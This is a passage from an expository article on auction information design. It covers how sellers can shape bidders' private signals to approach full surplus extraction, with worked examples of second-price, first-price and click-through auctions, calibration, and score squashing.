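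### Bidding 0.99 for an item worth 0.03

Badanidiyuru and colleagues create such an occasion with three bidders and a small number e. With e = 0.01, the two possible profiles are:

| Profile | Probability | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Somebody always values the item at 1, so revenue can't exceed 1. With public signals, the seller earns almost none of this. Bidder 1 values the item more than bidder 2 in both profiles, so after any announcement she outbids bidder 2 and makes either the highest or the second-highest bid. The price therefore never exceeds her bid, which averages 0.99 · 0.02 + 0.01 · 1 = 0.0298 over all announcements. The seller earns exactly this amount by disclosing nothing and 0.0297 by disclosing everything.

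Suppose instead that the seller privately tells bidders 2 and 3 which profile has occurred and tells bidder 1 nothing. Bidders 2 and 3 know their values, so it is a dominant strategy for them to bid those values. The best bid against bidder 1 is then 1 in the common profile, from bidder 3, and 0.99 in the rare one, from bidder 2. Her expected profit depends on her bid as follows:

| Bidder 1's bid | When she wins | Expected profit |
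|---|---|---|
| Below 0.99 | Never | 0 |
| Between 0.99 and 1 | Rare profile only | 0.01 · (1 − 0.99) = 0.0001 |
| Above 1 | Always | 0.0001 − 0.99 · (1 − 0.02) = −0.9701 |

Her best bid is between 0.99 and 1, more than thirty times her average value. In 99 auctions out of 100 she loses to bidder 3 and pays nothing, so the item's low value in those auctions doesn't affect her payoff. In the remaining auction she wins an item worth 1 and pays 0.99. Winning now means the item is worth more than she expected, the reverse of the winner's curse.

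In the common profile bidder 3 wins, but bidder 1's bid sets the price, so bidder 3 pays at least 0.99 for an item she could have had for 0.02 under full disclosure. In the rare profile bidder 1 pays 0.99. The allocation is efficient in both cases, and revenue is at least 0.99, compared with at most 0.03 for any public signal. As e shrinks, revenue from the private signals approaches 1 while the best public revenue approaches 0, so the ratio of private to public revenue grows without limit.

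Bidder 1 makes the high bid because she believes that bidder 3 knows her own value and will bid it. If bidder 3 bid only 0.9 in the common profile, bidder 1 would win and pay 0.9 for an item worth 0.02. Bidder 1's expected gain is so small that a chance of about 1 in 8,700 of such a low bid would eliminate it. But she would not lose money if bidder 3 stayed out of the auction, because she would then pay bidder 2's bid of 0.01 for an item worth 0.02.

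Bidder 1 bids far above her average value, but this is not reckless, because the item might be worth 1 to her. Liu and colleagues rule out only bids above the highest value that a bidder still thinks possible, so they would allow hers. Badanidiyuru and colleagues assume only that bidders with a dominant strategy use it, which excludes equilibria where one bidder bids an enormous sum and the others bid zero. Under that assumption, revenue is at least 0.99 in every equilibrium.

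### Pairing every profile with a rare alternative

Bidder 1 would still bid above 0.99 even if the rare profile occurred only once in a million auctions, because she would earn a small expected profit from bids between 0.99 and 1 and none from lower bids. A seller can therefore raise the price in a common profile by mixing a rare one into it.

Badanidiyuru and colleagues require that a different bidder have the highest value in each profile of such a pair. The highest value in the common profile is h, and the second-highest value in the rare profile is just below h. The seller tells everyone except the bidder with the highest value in the rare profile which profile has occurred. That uninformed bidder then bids at least the rare profile's second-highest value, so the seller earns nearly h in the common profile.

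The general theorem shows how to find a rare partner for every profile. It assumes that the seller knows all the values, that each bidder has finitely many possible values, that zero is one of them, and that every combination of the bidders' possible values occurs with positive probability. The last two assumptions make it possible to construct the rare profiles. Even if no suitable second-highest value exists just below h, the seller can produce an estimate of that size by mixing occasions when a bidder's value is high with occasions when it is zero.

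Suppose two bidders independently value the item at 0, 1 or 2, with equal probability, and bidder 1 turns out to value it at 1 and bidder 2 at 0. The seller wants a price of nearly 1. Bidder 2 has to supply the losing bid, although the item is worthless to her. The seller sends her a signal that covers this profile and, rarely, two others. In 2,000 auctions where she receives that signal, the counts might be:

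| Bidder 1's value | Bidder 2's value | Auctions | Bidder 1's bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,980 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 2 | 11 | 0.9 |

In the first row, the seller tells bidder 1 her value. In the other two rows, the seller sends her the same message. Her average value over the 20 auctions in those rows is (9 · 2 + 11 · 0)/20 = 0.9, so she bids 0.9.

Bidder 2 knows that the item is almost certainly worthless to her, with an average value of only 0.02. But if she bids between 0.9 and 1, she wins only the 20 auctions in which the item is worth 2 to her, and gains 1.1 in each. If she bids below 0.9, she never wins. If she bids above 1, she also wins the other 1,980 auctions and loses 1 in each. She therefore bids between 0.9 and 1, so bidder 1 pays at least 0.9 in the first row.

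Bidder 1 must not be able to tell the last two rows apart. If she learned her exact value there, she would bid 2 or 0, and when she bid 0, bidder 2 could profit by winning at a price of 0 with any small positive bid. Because she can't distinguish the rows, she bids 0.9 in both. The seller can raise that bid to 0.99, or even closer to 1, by slightly increasing the share of the (2, 2) profile.

The seller builds a similar signal for each of the other profiles. When two bidders share the highest value, competition already raises the price to that value. The rare partners use up some probability from real profiles, but the seller can make this amount as small as necessary, so the lost revenue is negligible. Expected revenue then approaches the ceiling:

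| Signals and auction | Revenue |
|---|---|
| Full disclosure, second-price auction | 5/9 |
| No disclosure, second-price auction | 9/9 |
| Best signals about each bidder's own value, any auction | 12/9 |
| Signals with rare alternatives, second-price auction | close to 13/9 |
| Ceiling | 13/9 |

The figure of 12/9 comes from Cai and colleagues' earlier example. Here the seller keeps the ordinary second-price rule and earns more, because each bidder's signal also depends on what the item is worth to her rival.

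### The part that remains out of reach

A rare partner needs a second bidder who could conceivably value the item enough. Call the bidder with the highest possible value the favourite, and let c be the highest value that anyone else could ever have. If the favourite's value is above c, the other bidders have no reason to bid that much, and the price stops at about c. Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that the seller can come arbitrarily close to

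M − E[max(v_f − c, 0)],

where M is the ceiling and v_f is the favourite's value. The subtracted term is the average amount by which her value exceeds anything her rivals could bid.

For example, if bidder 1's possible values change from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 3 and bidder 2's stay the same, the ceiling rises from 13/9 to 16/9. The favourite's value exceeds c = 2 by 1 in a third of auctions, so the seller loses 1/3 on average and can still approach only 13/9. If both bidders have the same possible values, this loss is zero. In the standard example, with values rounded to steps of 0.01 between 0 and 1, the ceiling is 0.668 and the seller can get as close to it as she likes.

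The two assumptions about possible values also exclude some auctions. When the only profiles are (1, 2) and (7, 7), bidder 1 never values the item strictly more than bidder 2, so no rare profile could make her compete. The three-bidder example also fails the assumptions, since nobody's value is ever zero and only two profiles can occur. The construction still works there because the rare profile already has the form it needs.

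Badanidiyuru and colleagues show that a seller using this scheme can wait until a profile occurs and then compute the signals for it, in time that depends on the number of bidders and the total number of their possible values. Ten bidders with ten possible values each have 100 values in total but can produce ten billion profiles, too many to prepare signals for in advance. The researchers had online advertising in mind, where a platform may describe a visitor by thousands of features.

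### When the winner pays her own bid

In a first-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. A loser's high bid no longer sets the price directly, but it can still keep the winner from bidding less. The seller therefore has to make the winner expect that a lower bid would lose.

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2017), in *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures*, study how much revenue can vary with what bidders know. Their short introduction to that paper begins with two bidders who place the same value on the item, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Welfare averages 1/2 whoever wins.

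- If both know the value, or if neither knows anything, they compete until no profit is left and the seller earns 1/2.
- If one knows the value and the other knows nothing, the informed bidder bids half of it, the other bids at random between 0 and 1/2, and the seller earns 1/3.
- The lowest possible revenue, under any information structure and in any equilibrium, is 1/6.

With two independent uniform values, the seller must also get the item to the bidder who values it most. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris find that the seller can earn the full 2/3 if the bidders don't have to know their own values. They describe the information that achieves this as relatively precise about the highest value but imprecise about who has it. The bidders then bid aggressively enough to compete away their profits, and the item still goes to the one with the higher value.

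A simple scheme, which is not theirs, shows how such information can work. The seller announces the higher value, h, to both bidders and privately suggests a bid to each, without saying which of them has the higher value. A bidder's margin is h minus her suggested bid. The bidder with the higher value gets some margin g, and the other gets a larger one, which is more than m times g with probability 1/m. For example, it is more than ten times g with probability 1/10. The seller caps all margins at h/2, so every suggested bid is at least h/2.

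A bidder cannot gain by bidding less than the seller suggests. She wins only when she has the higher value, and then her profit is g. If she lowers her bid enough to double that profit, she wins half as often, and the same trade-off applies to any other reduction down to h/2. She also cannot gain by bidding more. She would win additional auctions only when she has the lower value. Her value in those auctions averages h/2, and she would pay more than that for the item. Following the suggestions is therefore an equilibrium, and the bidder with the higher value always wins.

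The seller can choose the distribution of g. If g is as likely to lie between h/4 and h/8 as between h/8 and h/16, and so on through a long series of halvings, a bidder who receives a typical suggestion thinks she is almost equally likely to have the higher or the lower value. The suggested bids may be very close to h. When the margins range from h/2 down to a millionth of h/2, the winner's margin averages 0.036 · h and the seller earns 0.643. Widening the range brings revenue closer to 2/3, but slowly. When the largest margin is 10²⁰ times the smallest, revenue is 0.659.

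Both parts of the information matter. If the seller announced h but sent no private suggestions, each bidder would think she had an even chance of valuing the item at h and would otherwise expect a value of h/2. Both would bid 3h/4, and the winner would be decided by a coin toss. If the seller announced both h and which bidder had that value, that bidder would need to bid only about h/2 to keep her rival out.

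| What the two uniform bidders learn | Revenue | Bidder surplus | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The higher value | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The higher value and who has it | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| The higher value and a private suggested bid | close to 2/3 | close to 0 | 2/3 |
| Only the rival's value | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| The signals that minimise revenue | 0.096 | 0.571 | 2/3 |

The fourth row is the worst case for welfare, an example from Bergemann, Brooks and Morris in which the item always goes to the bidder who values it less. Each bidder sees her rival's value but not her own, and bids half of what she sees. (They write that she bids her rival's full value, but she would then lose money whenever she won.) She wins when her own value is lower than her rival's. In those cases her value is on average half her rival's, so she breaks even on average.

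The last row shows the seller's minimum revenue. The seller draws two independent signals, gives the higher one to the bidder with the higher value, and arranges that this signal always equals the lower of the two values. Bidders who use these signals well bid so little that the seller earns 5/3 − π/2, or about 0.096. Depending on what the bidders know, the same auction with the same values can earn the seller anything from about a seventh of the ceiling to all of it. If the bidders know their own values, the seller can't earn the full ceiling, because each bidder can then secure some profit.

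The signals in the last row are statistically independent. Liu and colleagues point out, however, that the structure that leaves bidders with no surplus in an efficient first-price auction relies on correlation between the signals.

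## Whether the signals themselves must be correlated

To earn the full surplus, a seller needs one bidder's signal to help predict what the item is worth to a rival bidder. The signal doesn't also have to help predict which signal the rival received, although economists call both relationships correlation.

### Two meanings of independence

In their work on click-through auctions, Bergemann and colleagues call an information structure independent if

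E[rᵢ | s₁, …, s_N] = E[rᵢ | sᵢ] for every bidder i,

where rᵢ is her click-through rate, and correlated otherwise. With the value vᵢ in place of the rate, this is what "correlated" has meant so far.

He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz (2021), in *Private Private Information*, compare the signals only with one another. They call signals private private if they are statistically independent:

Pr(s₁, …, s_N) = Pr(s₁) · … · Pr(s_N).

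A bidder who receives such a signal learns nothing about her rivals' signals. The formula does not include values.

A structure can meet either definition without meeting the other. After a public announcement, each bidder knows exactly what her rival heard, so the signals are statistically dependent. But she would learn nothing new from seeing her rival's signal, so the structure is independent in Bergemann and colleagues' sense. Their first example, with scores just below or just above 3/4, is correlated in their sense, but the scores are statistically independent because all four pairs occur with probability 1/4.

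He and colleagues give an example of signals that are independent but jointly informative. Three people each see their own fair coin toss, and the unknown state is whichever side came up more often. Each toss matches the state three quarters of the time and gives no information about the other two tosses, but the three together determine the state.

They warn against confusing this with signals that have independent errors. Suppose a painting is equally likely to be genuine or fake, and each of several appraisers independently judges it correctly with probability 3/4. Their opinions are as accurate as the coins but statistically dependent. An appraiser who thinks the painting is genuine expects a colleague to agree with probability 5/8, because both are probably right.

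### Two conditions for full extraction

Liu and colleagues ask how much a seller can earn in a second-price auction if the signals must be statistically independent. They assume that the bidders' values are symmetric but allow them to be correlated. Apart from one exception described below, they prove that the seller can earn the whole of the maximum expected welfare. In the equilibrium they construct, each signal is a number, and each bidder bids the number she receives. The signals meet two conditions:

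- The bidder with the highest signal always has the highest value.
- Given all the signals, that bidder's expected value equals the second-highest signal.

The first condition makes the allocation efficient. The second leaves the winner no profit on average, because the second-highest signal is the price.

For any given set of signals, no bidder gains by changing her bid. If the winner bids less, she either still wins at the same price or loses, and her expected profit is zero in both cases. A loser could win only by paying the highest signal. By the first condition, her expected value is no higher than the winner's, so it is at most the second-highest signal, and she would lose money.

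This argument works for each combination of signals separately, so a bidder who secretly learned her rivals' signals would still have no reason to change her bid. With Crémer and McLean's side bets, she would profit from learning them.

The last step is to find independent signals that meet both conditions. The second condition requires the highest value to equal the second-highest signal plus noise that averages zero. Liu and colleagues draw the signals independently and uniformly from an interval. They place the interval so that the second-highest signal has the same average as the highest value, and they make the interval short enough that the highest value varies more than that signal. The seller can then match values to signals in the required way.

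This fails if the highest value never varies. Suppose one of two bidders values the item at 1 and the other at 1/2, and each is equally likely to have the higher value. The second-highest signal would always have to be 1, so both bidders would receive the same signal and a coin toss would pick the winner.

Liu and colleagues show that the seller can still come arbitrarily close to the ceiling. With two bidders, the seller tells bidder 1 which of them has the higher value and tells bidder 2 nothing. Bidder 2 bids 0.99, and bidder 1 bids 1 if her value is higher and 0.98 if it is lower. The bidder with the higher value always wins, and the seller earns 0.985 on average.

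The weak point is that bidder 1 sometimes bids 0.98 for an item she knows is worth 1/2, which is safe only because she expects to lose. Elsewhere, Liu and colleagues rule out bids that a bidder knows exceed her value. The seller can satisfy that rule by occasionally sending bidder 1 the low signal when her value is 1, which lowers welfare slightly.

### Independent signals for two uniform bidders

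In the standard example of two independent values uniform on [0, 1], the interval [1/2, 1] is short enough. Let h be the higher value. The seller's rule has three steps:

1. Draw the low signal b uniformly between 1/2 and (1 + h)/2.
2. Draw the high signal uniformly between b and 1.
3. Send the high signal to the bidder with the higher value and the low signal to the other.

The lower value does not affect the signals. If the values are 0.6 and 0.3, for example, the low signal falls between 0.5 and 0.8. If the low signal is 0.7, the high signal falls between 0.7 and 1.

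The signals are independent, which can be checked from their joint density. The density of h is 2h, the density of the low signal b given h is 2/h, and the density of the high signal given b is 1/(1 − b). Their product is 4/(1 − b), which doesn't depend on h. A low signal of b can come from any h between 2b − 1 and 1, an interval of length 2(1 − b), so integrating over h gives a density of 8 for every pair of low and high signals. This is the same density as if the seller had drawn two independent signals uniformly from [1/2, 1] and sorted them.

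The calculation also shows that, given both signals, h is uniform between 2b − 1 and 1, so it averages b. The lower value is uniform between 0 and h, so it averages b/2. If s₁ is above s₂, bidder 1's expected value is s₂ and bidder 2's is s₂/2. Both conditions hold, so bidding the signals is an equilibrium. The price is the lower of two independent draws from [1/2, 1], so it averages 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, which equals the full expected welfare.

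The loser therefore bids twice what the item is worth to her on average. The winner breaks even only on average. When the price is 0.7, the winner's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 1, so she loses money half the time.

### Why a bidder goes 1/4 above her average

A bidder's signal is higher than her average value given that signal. Suppose bidder 1 receives s.

- With probability 2s − 1, her rival's signal is lower. It then averages (s + 1/2)/2, and so does her value.
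- With probability 2 − 2s, her rival's signal is higher. Her value then averages s/2.

Her overall average is

(2s − 1) · (s + 1/2)/2 + (2 − 2s) · s/2 = s − 1/4.

So she bids exactly 1/4 more than her average value for the item. For example, a bidder with a signal of 0.9 has an average value of 0.65. She wins 80 percent of the time, and then both her value and the price average 0.7. When she loses, her value averages only 0.45, which lowers her overall average but not her profit.

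These signals are not calibrated, but subtracting 1/4 from each one calibrates them. The bidders then receive signals between 1/4 and 3/4 and bid 1/4 more than their signals. If they bid only their signals, the price would average 5/12, less than the 1/2 that the seller earns by giving the bidders no information, so the seller's whole gain comes from the extra 1/4 in each bid.

The premium need not be the same for every signal. If the seller instead draws the signals from a very short interval around 2/3, the price is always about 2/3, and the auction works much like a fixed-price sale to whoever values the item more. A bidder with one of the lowest signals almost certainly has the lower value, which averages 1/3, so her premium is about 1/3. A bidder with one of the highest signals has almost no premium.

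In every version, a bidder learns from her own signal only the probability that she has the higher value. That probability, 2s − 1 in the example, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If she guessed who has the higher value from her own signal alone, she would be right three quarters of the time on average, while anyone who saw both signals would always be right. He and colleagues' results imply that the seller could not tell either bidder more about who has the higher value without telling the other less or making the signals dependent. Independence therefore limits what the bidders know, but full extraction doesn't require them to know more.

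### An equilibrium that costs nothing to leave

An equilibrium is strict if each bidder would be worse off with any other strategy while her rivals keep theirs. Bidding one's signal is not a strict equilibrium, because a bidder with signal s expects zero profit from every bid between 0 and s. If bidder 1 always bids 0 instead, her expected profit is still zero, and the price falls to 0. Bidder 2 then wins with any positive bid and has no reason to stop bidding her signal, so this is also an equilibrium, and the seller earns nothing in it.

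The same signals have other equilibria that are strict. Suppose each bidder with signal s bids cs, where c is at least 1/2 and below 1.

- If her rival's signal t is lower, winning gives her an item worth t on average for a price of ct, so she gains.
- If t is higher, winning would give her an item worth s/2 on average for a price of ct, so she would lose money.

She therefore wants to beat exactly the rivals with lower signals, and she does so by bidding cs. The right bidder always wins, and revenue is 2c/3.

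| Bids, with the same signals throughout | Strict? | Revenue | Bidder surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bid their signals | No | 0.667 | 0 |
| Both bid 99 percent of their signals | Yes | 0.660 | 0.007 |
| Both bid half their signals | Yes | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Bidder 1 bids 0, bidder 2 bids her signal | No | 0 | 0.500 |

A small discount thus produces a strict equilibrium close to the ceiling. This works because the loser's value averages only half the winner's. If both bidders always had the same value, a bidder who narrowly lost could have won at a profit, so she would raise her bid.

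Liu and colleagues' second theorem also shows that, for any positive e, some statistically independent signals have a strict and efficient equilibrium in which bidders bid their signals and revenue is within e of the ceiling. They start from signals in an interval no longer than e and adjust the winner's expected value so that it differs slightly from the price. The item is worth slightly less to the winner than she pays if the price is in the lower half of the range between the bottom of the interval and her signal, and slightly more if the price is in the upper half. The gains outweigh the losses.

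Any change of bid now has a cost. Bidding slightly less than the signal loses some of the profitable purchases at the top of the range, and bidding below the halfway point leaves only unprofitable ones. Bidding more than the signal adds purchases at prices above the item's expected value.

However, a mistake loses a bidder very little. When revenue is near the ceiling, the bidders' combined surplus is at most e, so no bidder can lose more than e by bidding 0. In Liu and colleagues' construction, the surplus is below e². With e = 0.01, a bidder who always bid 0 would give up less than 0.0001 on average.

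Strictness also doesn't determine which equilibrium the bidders play, since bidding half the signal is as strict an equilibrium as bidding 99 percent of it. Badanidiyuru and colleagues' three-bidder example is stronger in this respect, because it relies on bidders with dominant strategies. In the uniform example here, no bidder has a dominant strategy, because the best fraction of the signal to bid depends on the fraction the rival bids.

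### Which kind of correlation matters

For two uniform bidders in a second-price auction, the highest revenue in each case is:

| | Rival's signal adds nothing about a bidder's own value | Rival's signal changes her estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Signals statistically independent | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Signals statistically dependent | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The left-hand column is the earlier bound for two bidders. It holds whenever a bidder's estimate would stay the same if she saw her rival's signal, even if the signals are not statistically independent.

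For the lower right-hand cell, Liu and colleagues give a simple scheme with dependent signals. The seller takes a noisy reading of the highest value and computes the expected highest value given that reading. All bidders receive this number except one with the highest value, who receives a somewhat larger number. Each bidder bids the number she receives, so the bidder with the larger number wins and pays, on average, exactly what the item is worth to her. Letting the signals depend on one another makes the scheme easier to describe but does not raise revenue.

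The seller needs the price to be informative about the winner's value. The price is a rival's bid, so the rival's signal must be informative too, but the winner doesn't need to be able to predict that signal. Side bets, by contrast, work only if a bidder's own information helps her predict her rival's report.

### Whether independence protects bidders

In a second-price auction where the seller designs the signals, independent information does not protect bidders' profits, although results like McAfee and Reny's suggest that it would. Liu and colleagues quote an earlier version of He and colleagues' paper, which gives full surplus extraction as an example of what can go wrong when people lose their privacy.

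Requiring independent signals can even prevent the outcomes that are best for bidders. With dependent signals, the seller could tell the highest-value bidder what the item is worth to her and send everyone else a signal of 0. The others would bid 0 and the winner would pay nothing, so the bidders would keep the full 2/3 in the uniform example. Liu and colleagues prove that this is impossible with independent signals unless all bidders always have the same value. An efficient auction needs different bidders to win on different occasions, so at least two must sometimes make positive bids. If their signals are independent, they will sometimes do so at the same time, and the price will then be positive. In the uniform example, independent signals cannot bring bidder surplus arbitrarily close to 2/3.

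Liu and colleagues also show that when values are independent, independent signals can produce any efficient division between full extraction and the full-disclosure outcome. The seller can't choose between the two rules at random, because each bidder's signal might then reveal which rule was in force and so help predict her rival's signal. Instead, the seller reveals values above a cutoff t and uses the zero-profit signals when both values are below it. If only one value is below t, that bidder receives an independent signal from the same low range. With two uniform bidders and a short range of low signals, the bidders keep about (1 − t²)/3 and the seller earns about (1 + t²)/3.

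Liu and colleagues also give a practical reason for wanting independent signals. An advertising platform may compute each bidder's score from sensitive data about users. If a bidder's own score helped her predict her rivals' scores, she would learn something about what her rivals were shown. Requiring independent signals would prevent this without lowering the most the seller could earn.

A rule requiring each bidder's signal to depend only on her own value would limit revenue but would not necessarily help the bidders. With two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed, the seller would respond by disclosing nothing, which would also leave the bidders no surplus.

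## What calibration rules out, and what it leaves open

The seller in a click-through auction needs carefully built, nearly equal scores only because each score must be correct on average. Without that rule, the seller could choose scores so that bid times score equals some number k for the most valuable ad and 0.99k for every other ad. The advertiser with the most valuable ad would win and pay 99 percent of her value per click, so revenue would be 99 percent of maximum expected welfare.

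Without calibration, this works in any environment, however unequal the advertisers are. Calibration prevents it because an advertiser whose ad attracts clicks 2 percent of the time must have scores that average 2 percent.

### Why a seller would keep signals calibrated

When the winner pays for the item itself, bidders correct for any bias in the signals. If a seller sends "0.5" whenever a bidder's average value is 0.25, a bidder who knows the rule reads 0.5 as 0.25 and bids as if the seller had sent 0.25. Chen and colleagues therefore describe calibration as a consequence of the revelation principle, since it only relabels each signal with the estimate a Bayesian bidder would infer from it.

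That argument fails in a click-through auction with one ad space, because advertisers ignore their scores when they bid and so never correct a biased score. Calibration therefore does restrict the seller in this case, and it needs another justification.

Bergemann and colleagues point out that if click predictions are calibrated, ranking ads by bid times prediction is the same as ranking them by the expected value of showing each ad, given its prediction. They say this is why platforms recalibrate the output of complex click models before using it.

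Du and colleagues argue that calibration lets advertisers trust a platform's predictions. Platforms treat their prediction algorithms as trade secrets, so advertisers' bidding software, which needs an estimate for every ad view, can't check how the platform produced a prediction of 0.25. The software can still rely on that number if a quarter of the views given that prediction lead to clicks.

Bergemann and colleagues take their definition from Foster and Vohra's *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (1997). In that paper, two players meet repeatedly, and each plays the best response to her own calibrated forecast of what the other will do. Their play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, in which each player acts as if following a private recommendation that she has no reason to disobey.

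*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) states two guarantees that calibration gives someone who acts on predictions. Her average loss is what she would expect if the predictions were the best possible, and she could not reduce it by responding to them differently. Both guarantees assume that her loss depends only on her action and the outcome being predicted. In an auction, her loss also depends on whether she wins and at what price, and the seller can tie both to the outcome.

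### Squashed scores

Search engines have long used uncalibrated scores. According to Lahaie and McAfee, in *Efficient Ranking in Sponsored Search*, GoTo introduced the first search advertising auctions in 1998 and ranked ads purely by bid. In 2002 Google began to weight each bid by a quality score based on clicks, and the other major search engines followed. In 2007 Sébastien Lahaie and David Pennock proposed a family of rules between these two, in which the weight is the estimated click-through rate raised to a power between 0 (ranking by bid alone) and 1 (the usual ranking by bid times rate). A power below 1 brings the weights closer together, so the practice became known as squashing.

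Suppose two advertisers each value a click at 1, and their click-through rates are 0.16 and 0.04. Under the usual rule, which weights bids by click-through rate, the first advertiser wins and pays 0.04/0.16 = 0.25 per click. If the click-through rates are first raised to the power of 1/2, the weights become 0.4 and 0.2, and she pays 0.2/0.4 = 0.50 per click.

The gain depends on the bids. If the second advertiser values a click at 3, the first still wins under the usual rule, because 0.16 is more than 3 · 0.04 = 0.12. The first advertiser pays 0.75 per click, and the seller earns 0.12. With the squashed weights, the second advertiser wins with a score of 0.6 against 0.4. She pays 2 per click, but the seller earns only 0.08 because the click probability is 0.04. Welfare falls from 0.16 to 0.12.

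Lahaie and Pennock used numerical experiments to show that squashing can raise revenue. Mahdian and Sundararajan (2015), in *Robust Mechanisms for Sponsored Search*, proved that a modified form, linear squashing, is approximately optimal for revenue. In their model, the seller can't reliably estimate the distribution of bids without giving bidders a chance to manipulate the estimate. Bergemann and colleagues cite both papers for examples of scores that are not calibrated.

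Yahoo's chief economist, Preston McAfee, told The Register in 2010 that Yahoo had squashed its auctions since 2007, and compared squashing to handicapping in golf. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in search text advertising. He described squashing as one of Google's pricing practices, in which Google raised the runner-up's score and so raised the price the winner paid.

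But squashing can also correct a distortion, as Lahaie and McAfee show. Suppose 100 people have seen a new ad and 4 of them clicked. Other ads have a click-through rate of about 1 percent, and the platform counts this as another 100 views with 1 click. The best estimate is then (4 + 1)/200, or 2.5 percent. For another new ad with 1 click in 100 views, the best estimate is still 1 percent. The observed frequencies differ by a factor of 4, but the best estimates differ by a factor of 2.5. The platform would get the same ratio by raising the frequencies to the power 0.66.

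An ad's raw click frequency is unbiased, since it averages out to the true rate, but it is not calibrated, because ads with unusually high frequencies have usually been lucky. Lahaie and McAfee studied 200 keywords from Yahoo's logs for June 2010 and found that compressing click estimates, by raising them to powers well below 1, could make the allocation more efficient for both popular and rare keywords. So an outsider who sees a platform compress its estimates can't conclude that it is inflating prices.

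### A limit on revenue when bidders pay for winning

Calibration has its strongest effect when bidders pay for the item itself and take their signals at face value. With two bidders the price is the lower signal, which is at most half the sum of the two. Each signal averages the bidder's mean value μᵢ, so

R ≤ (μ₁ + μ₂)/2.

Unlike the earlier bound for signals about a bidder's own value, this limit covers every calibrated structure, however correlated the signals are, because bidders bid their signals by assumption. For two bidders with independent values uniform on [0, 1], revenue is at most 1/2, below the ceiling of 2/3. The seller can reach 2/3 in a second-price auction only if bidders bid above their average values, as they did with the statistically independent signals. If the mean values differ, revenue can't exceed the smaller one.

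With more bidders, the price is still at most half the sum of the two highest signals, so the expected price is at most half the sum of all the means. This limit grows with each added bidder. With three uniform bidders it is 3/4, the same as the ceiling, and with four or more it is above the ceiling and no longer restricts the price.

Du and colleagues find the best calibrated signals for any number of bidders when the item is an ad view that either leads to a click or doesn't. The bidders are symmetric, a click is worth 1 to each, and the winner pays for the view. In one of their examples there are three advertisers, and the chances that none, one, two or all three of them would get a click are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Working out their solution for these numbers gives the following signals:

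| Advertisers who would get a click | Probability | Signals | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.30 to two of them, 0 to the third | 0.30 |
| One | 0.4 | 0.51 to her and to one other, 0 to the third | 0.51 |
| Two | 0.4 | 1 to both, 0 to the third | 1 |
| Three | 0.1 | 1 to two of them, 0.30 or 0.51 to the third | 1 |

Two bids of 1 are enough to set a price of 1, so in the last row the seller can give one advertiser a lower signal without reducing the price. This raises the average click rate behind that signal, which lets the seller use it more often for advertisers who would get no click. Revenue is 0.73, compared with 0.5 under either full disclosure or no disclosure, and an upper bound of 0.9.

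If a coin toss settled the ties in the second row, the bidders would lose money on average. Du and colleagues fix this with slightly different signals around 0.51, arranged so that the advertiser who would get the click always bids a little more than her rival.

Calibrated signals can even push revenue above the ceiling. Suppose that a visitor would click on any of three ads or on none of them, with equal probability. The seller assigns these signals to the three advertisers in random order:

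| Visitor | Signals | Price | Value to the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would click on any ad | 1, 1, 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Would click on none | 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

Every signal is calibrated. In a typical pair of auctions, three advertisers receive the signal 1/3, and one of those three would get a click. Revenue averages 2/3 per auction, but the item is worth 1/2 on average, so the bidders lose an average of 1/6 per auction. An advertiser with the signal 1/3 never wins a visitor who would click, because two rivals bid 1 whenever the visitor would click on that advertiser's ad.

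Du and colleagues assume that bidders know only that their signals are calibrated, and bid those signals at face value. They also solve the problem for a seller who must let bidders break even on average. Whenever the unrestricted solution would exceed the ceiling, this seller can lower the signals for visitors who would click on nothing until the bidders no longer lose money on average. The seller then earns the full expected welfare. In the example, the seller lowers those signals to 0.

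### How payment per click gets around the limit

Calibration costs a click-through seller much less. Write s_W and s_L for the scores of the winner and the runner-up and r_W for the winner's true rate, with every value per click equal to 1. Revenue is the average of r_W · s_L/s_W, which splits into two parts:

R = E[s_L] + E[(s_L/s_W) · (r_W − s_W)].

The first part is what the seller would earn if the winner paid for the ad view and everyone bid her score. With two bidders, the half-sum limit applies to this part. The second part is the price per click multiplied by the difference between the clicks the winner gets and the clicks her score predicts.

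In the example with independent rates of 1/2 or 1 and scores just below or above 3/4, the first part is about 3/4. The winner's rate averages 7/8, so the second part is about 1/8, and the two add up to about 7/8, the ceiling. For two uniform bidders, the parts are close to 1/2 and 1/6.

If an ad's true click rate is higher than predicted when it wins, calibration requires the rate to be lower than predicted when it loses, so that the differences average out. The lower rate doesn't reduce the seller's revenue, because a losing ad gets no clicks and its owner pays nothing.

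### Bidders of unequal strength

The seller can make the scores nearly equal only if the advertisers' average rates are close. Suppose the rates are (1, 0.4) or (0.8, 0.2) with equal probability. The first advertiser's rate averages 0.9 and the second's averages 0.3. The first is always higher, so the ceiling on revenue is 0.9. But the first advertiser's calibrated score is at least 0.8 and her rival's is at most 0.4, so the price per click is at most 1/2, whatever the seller does.

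| Stronger advertiser's score | Weaker advertiser's score | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | True rate | 0.300 |
| Average, 0.9 | Average, 0.3 | 0.300 |
| True rate | Average, 0.3 | 0.300 |
| Average, 0.9 | True rate | 0.311 |

The last policy does better because it makes clicks most expensive when they are most frequent. The stronger advertiser's score is fixed at 0.9, so her price per click moves with her rival's rate. It is 0.4/0.9 when her own rate is 1 and 0.2/0.9 when it is 0.8. In general this policy earns

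μ₂ + Cov(r₁, r₂)/μ₁,

where the covariance measures how strongly the two rates rise and fall together. Here it is 0.01, which adds 0.01/0.9 to the 0.3 from the other policies.

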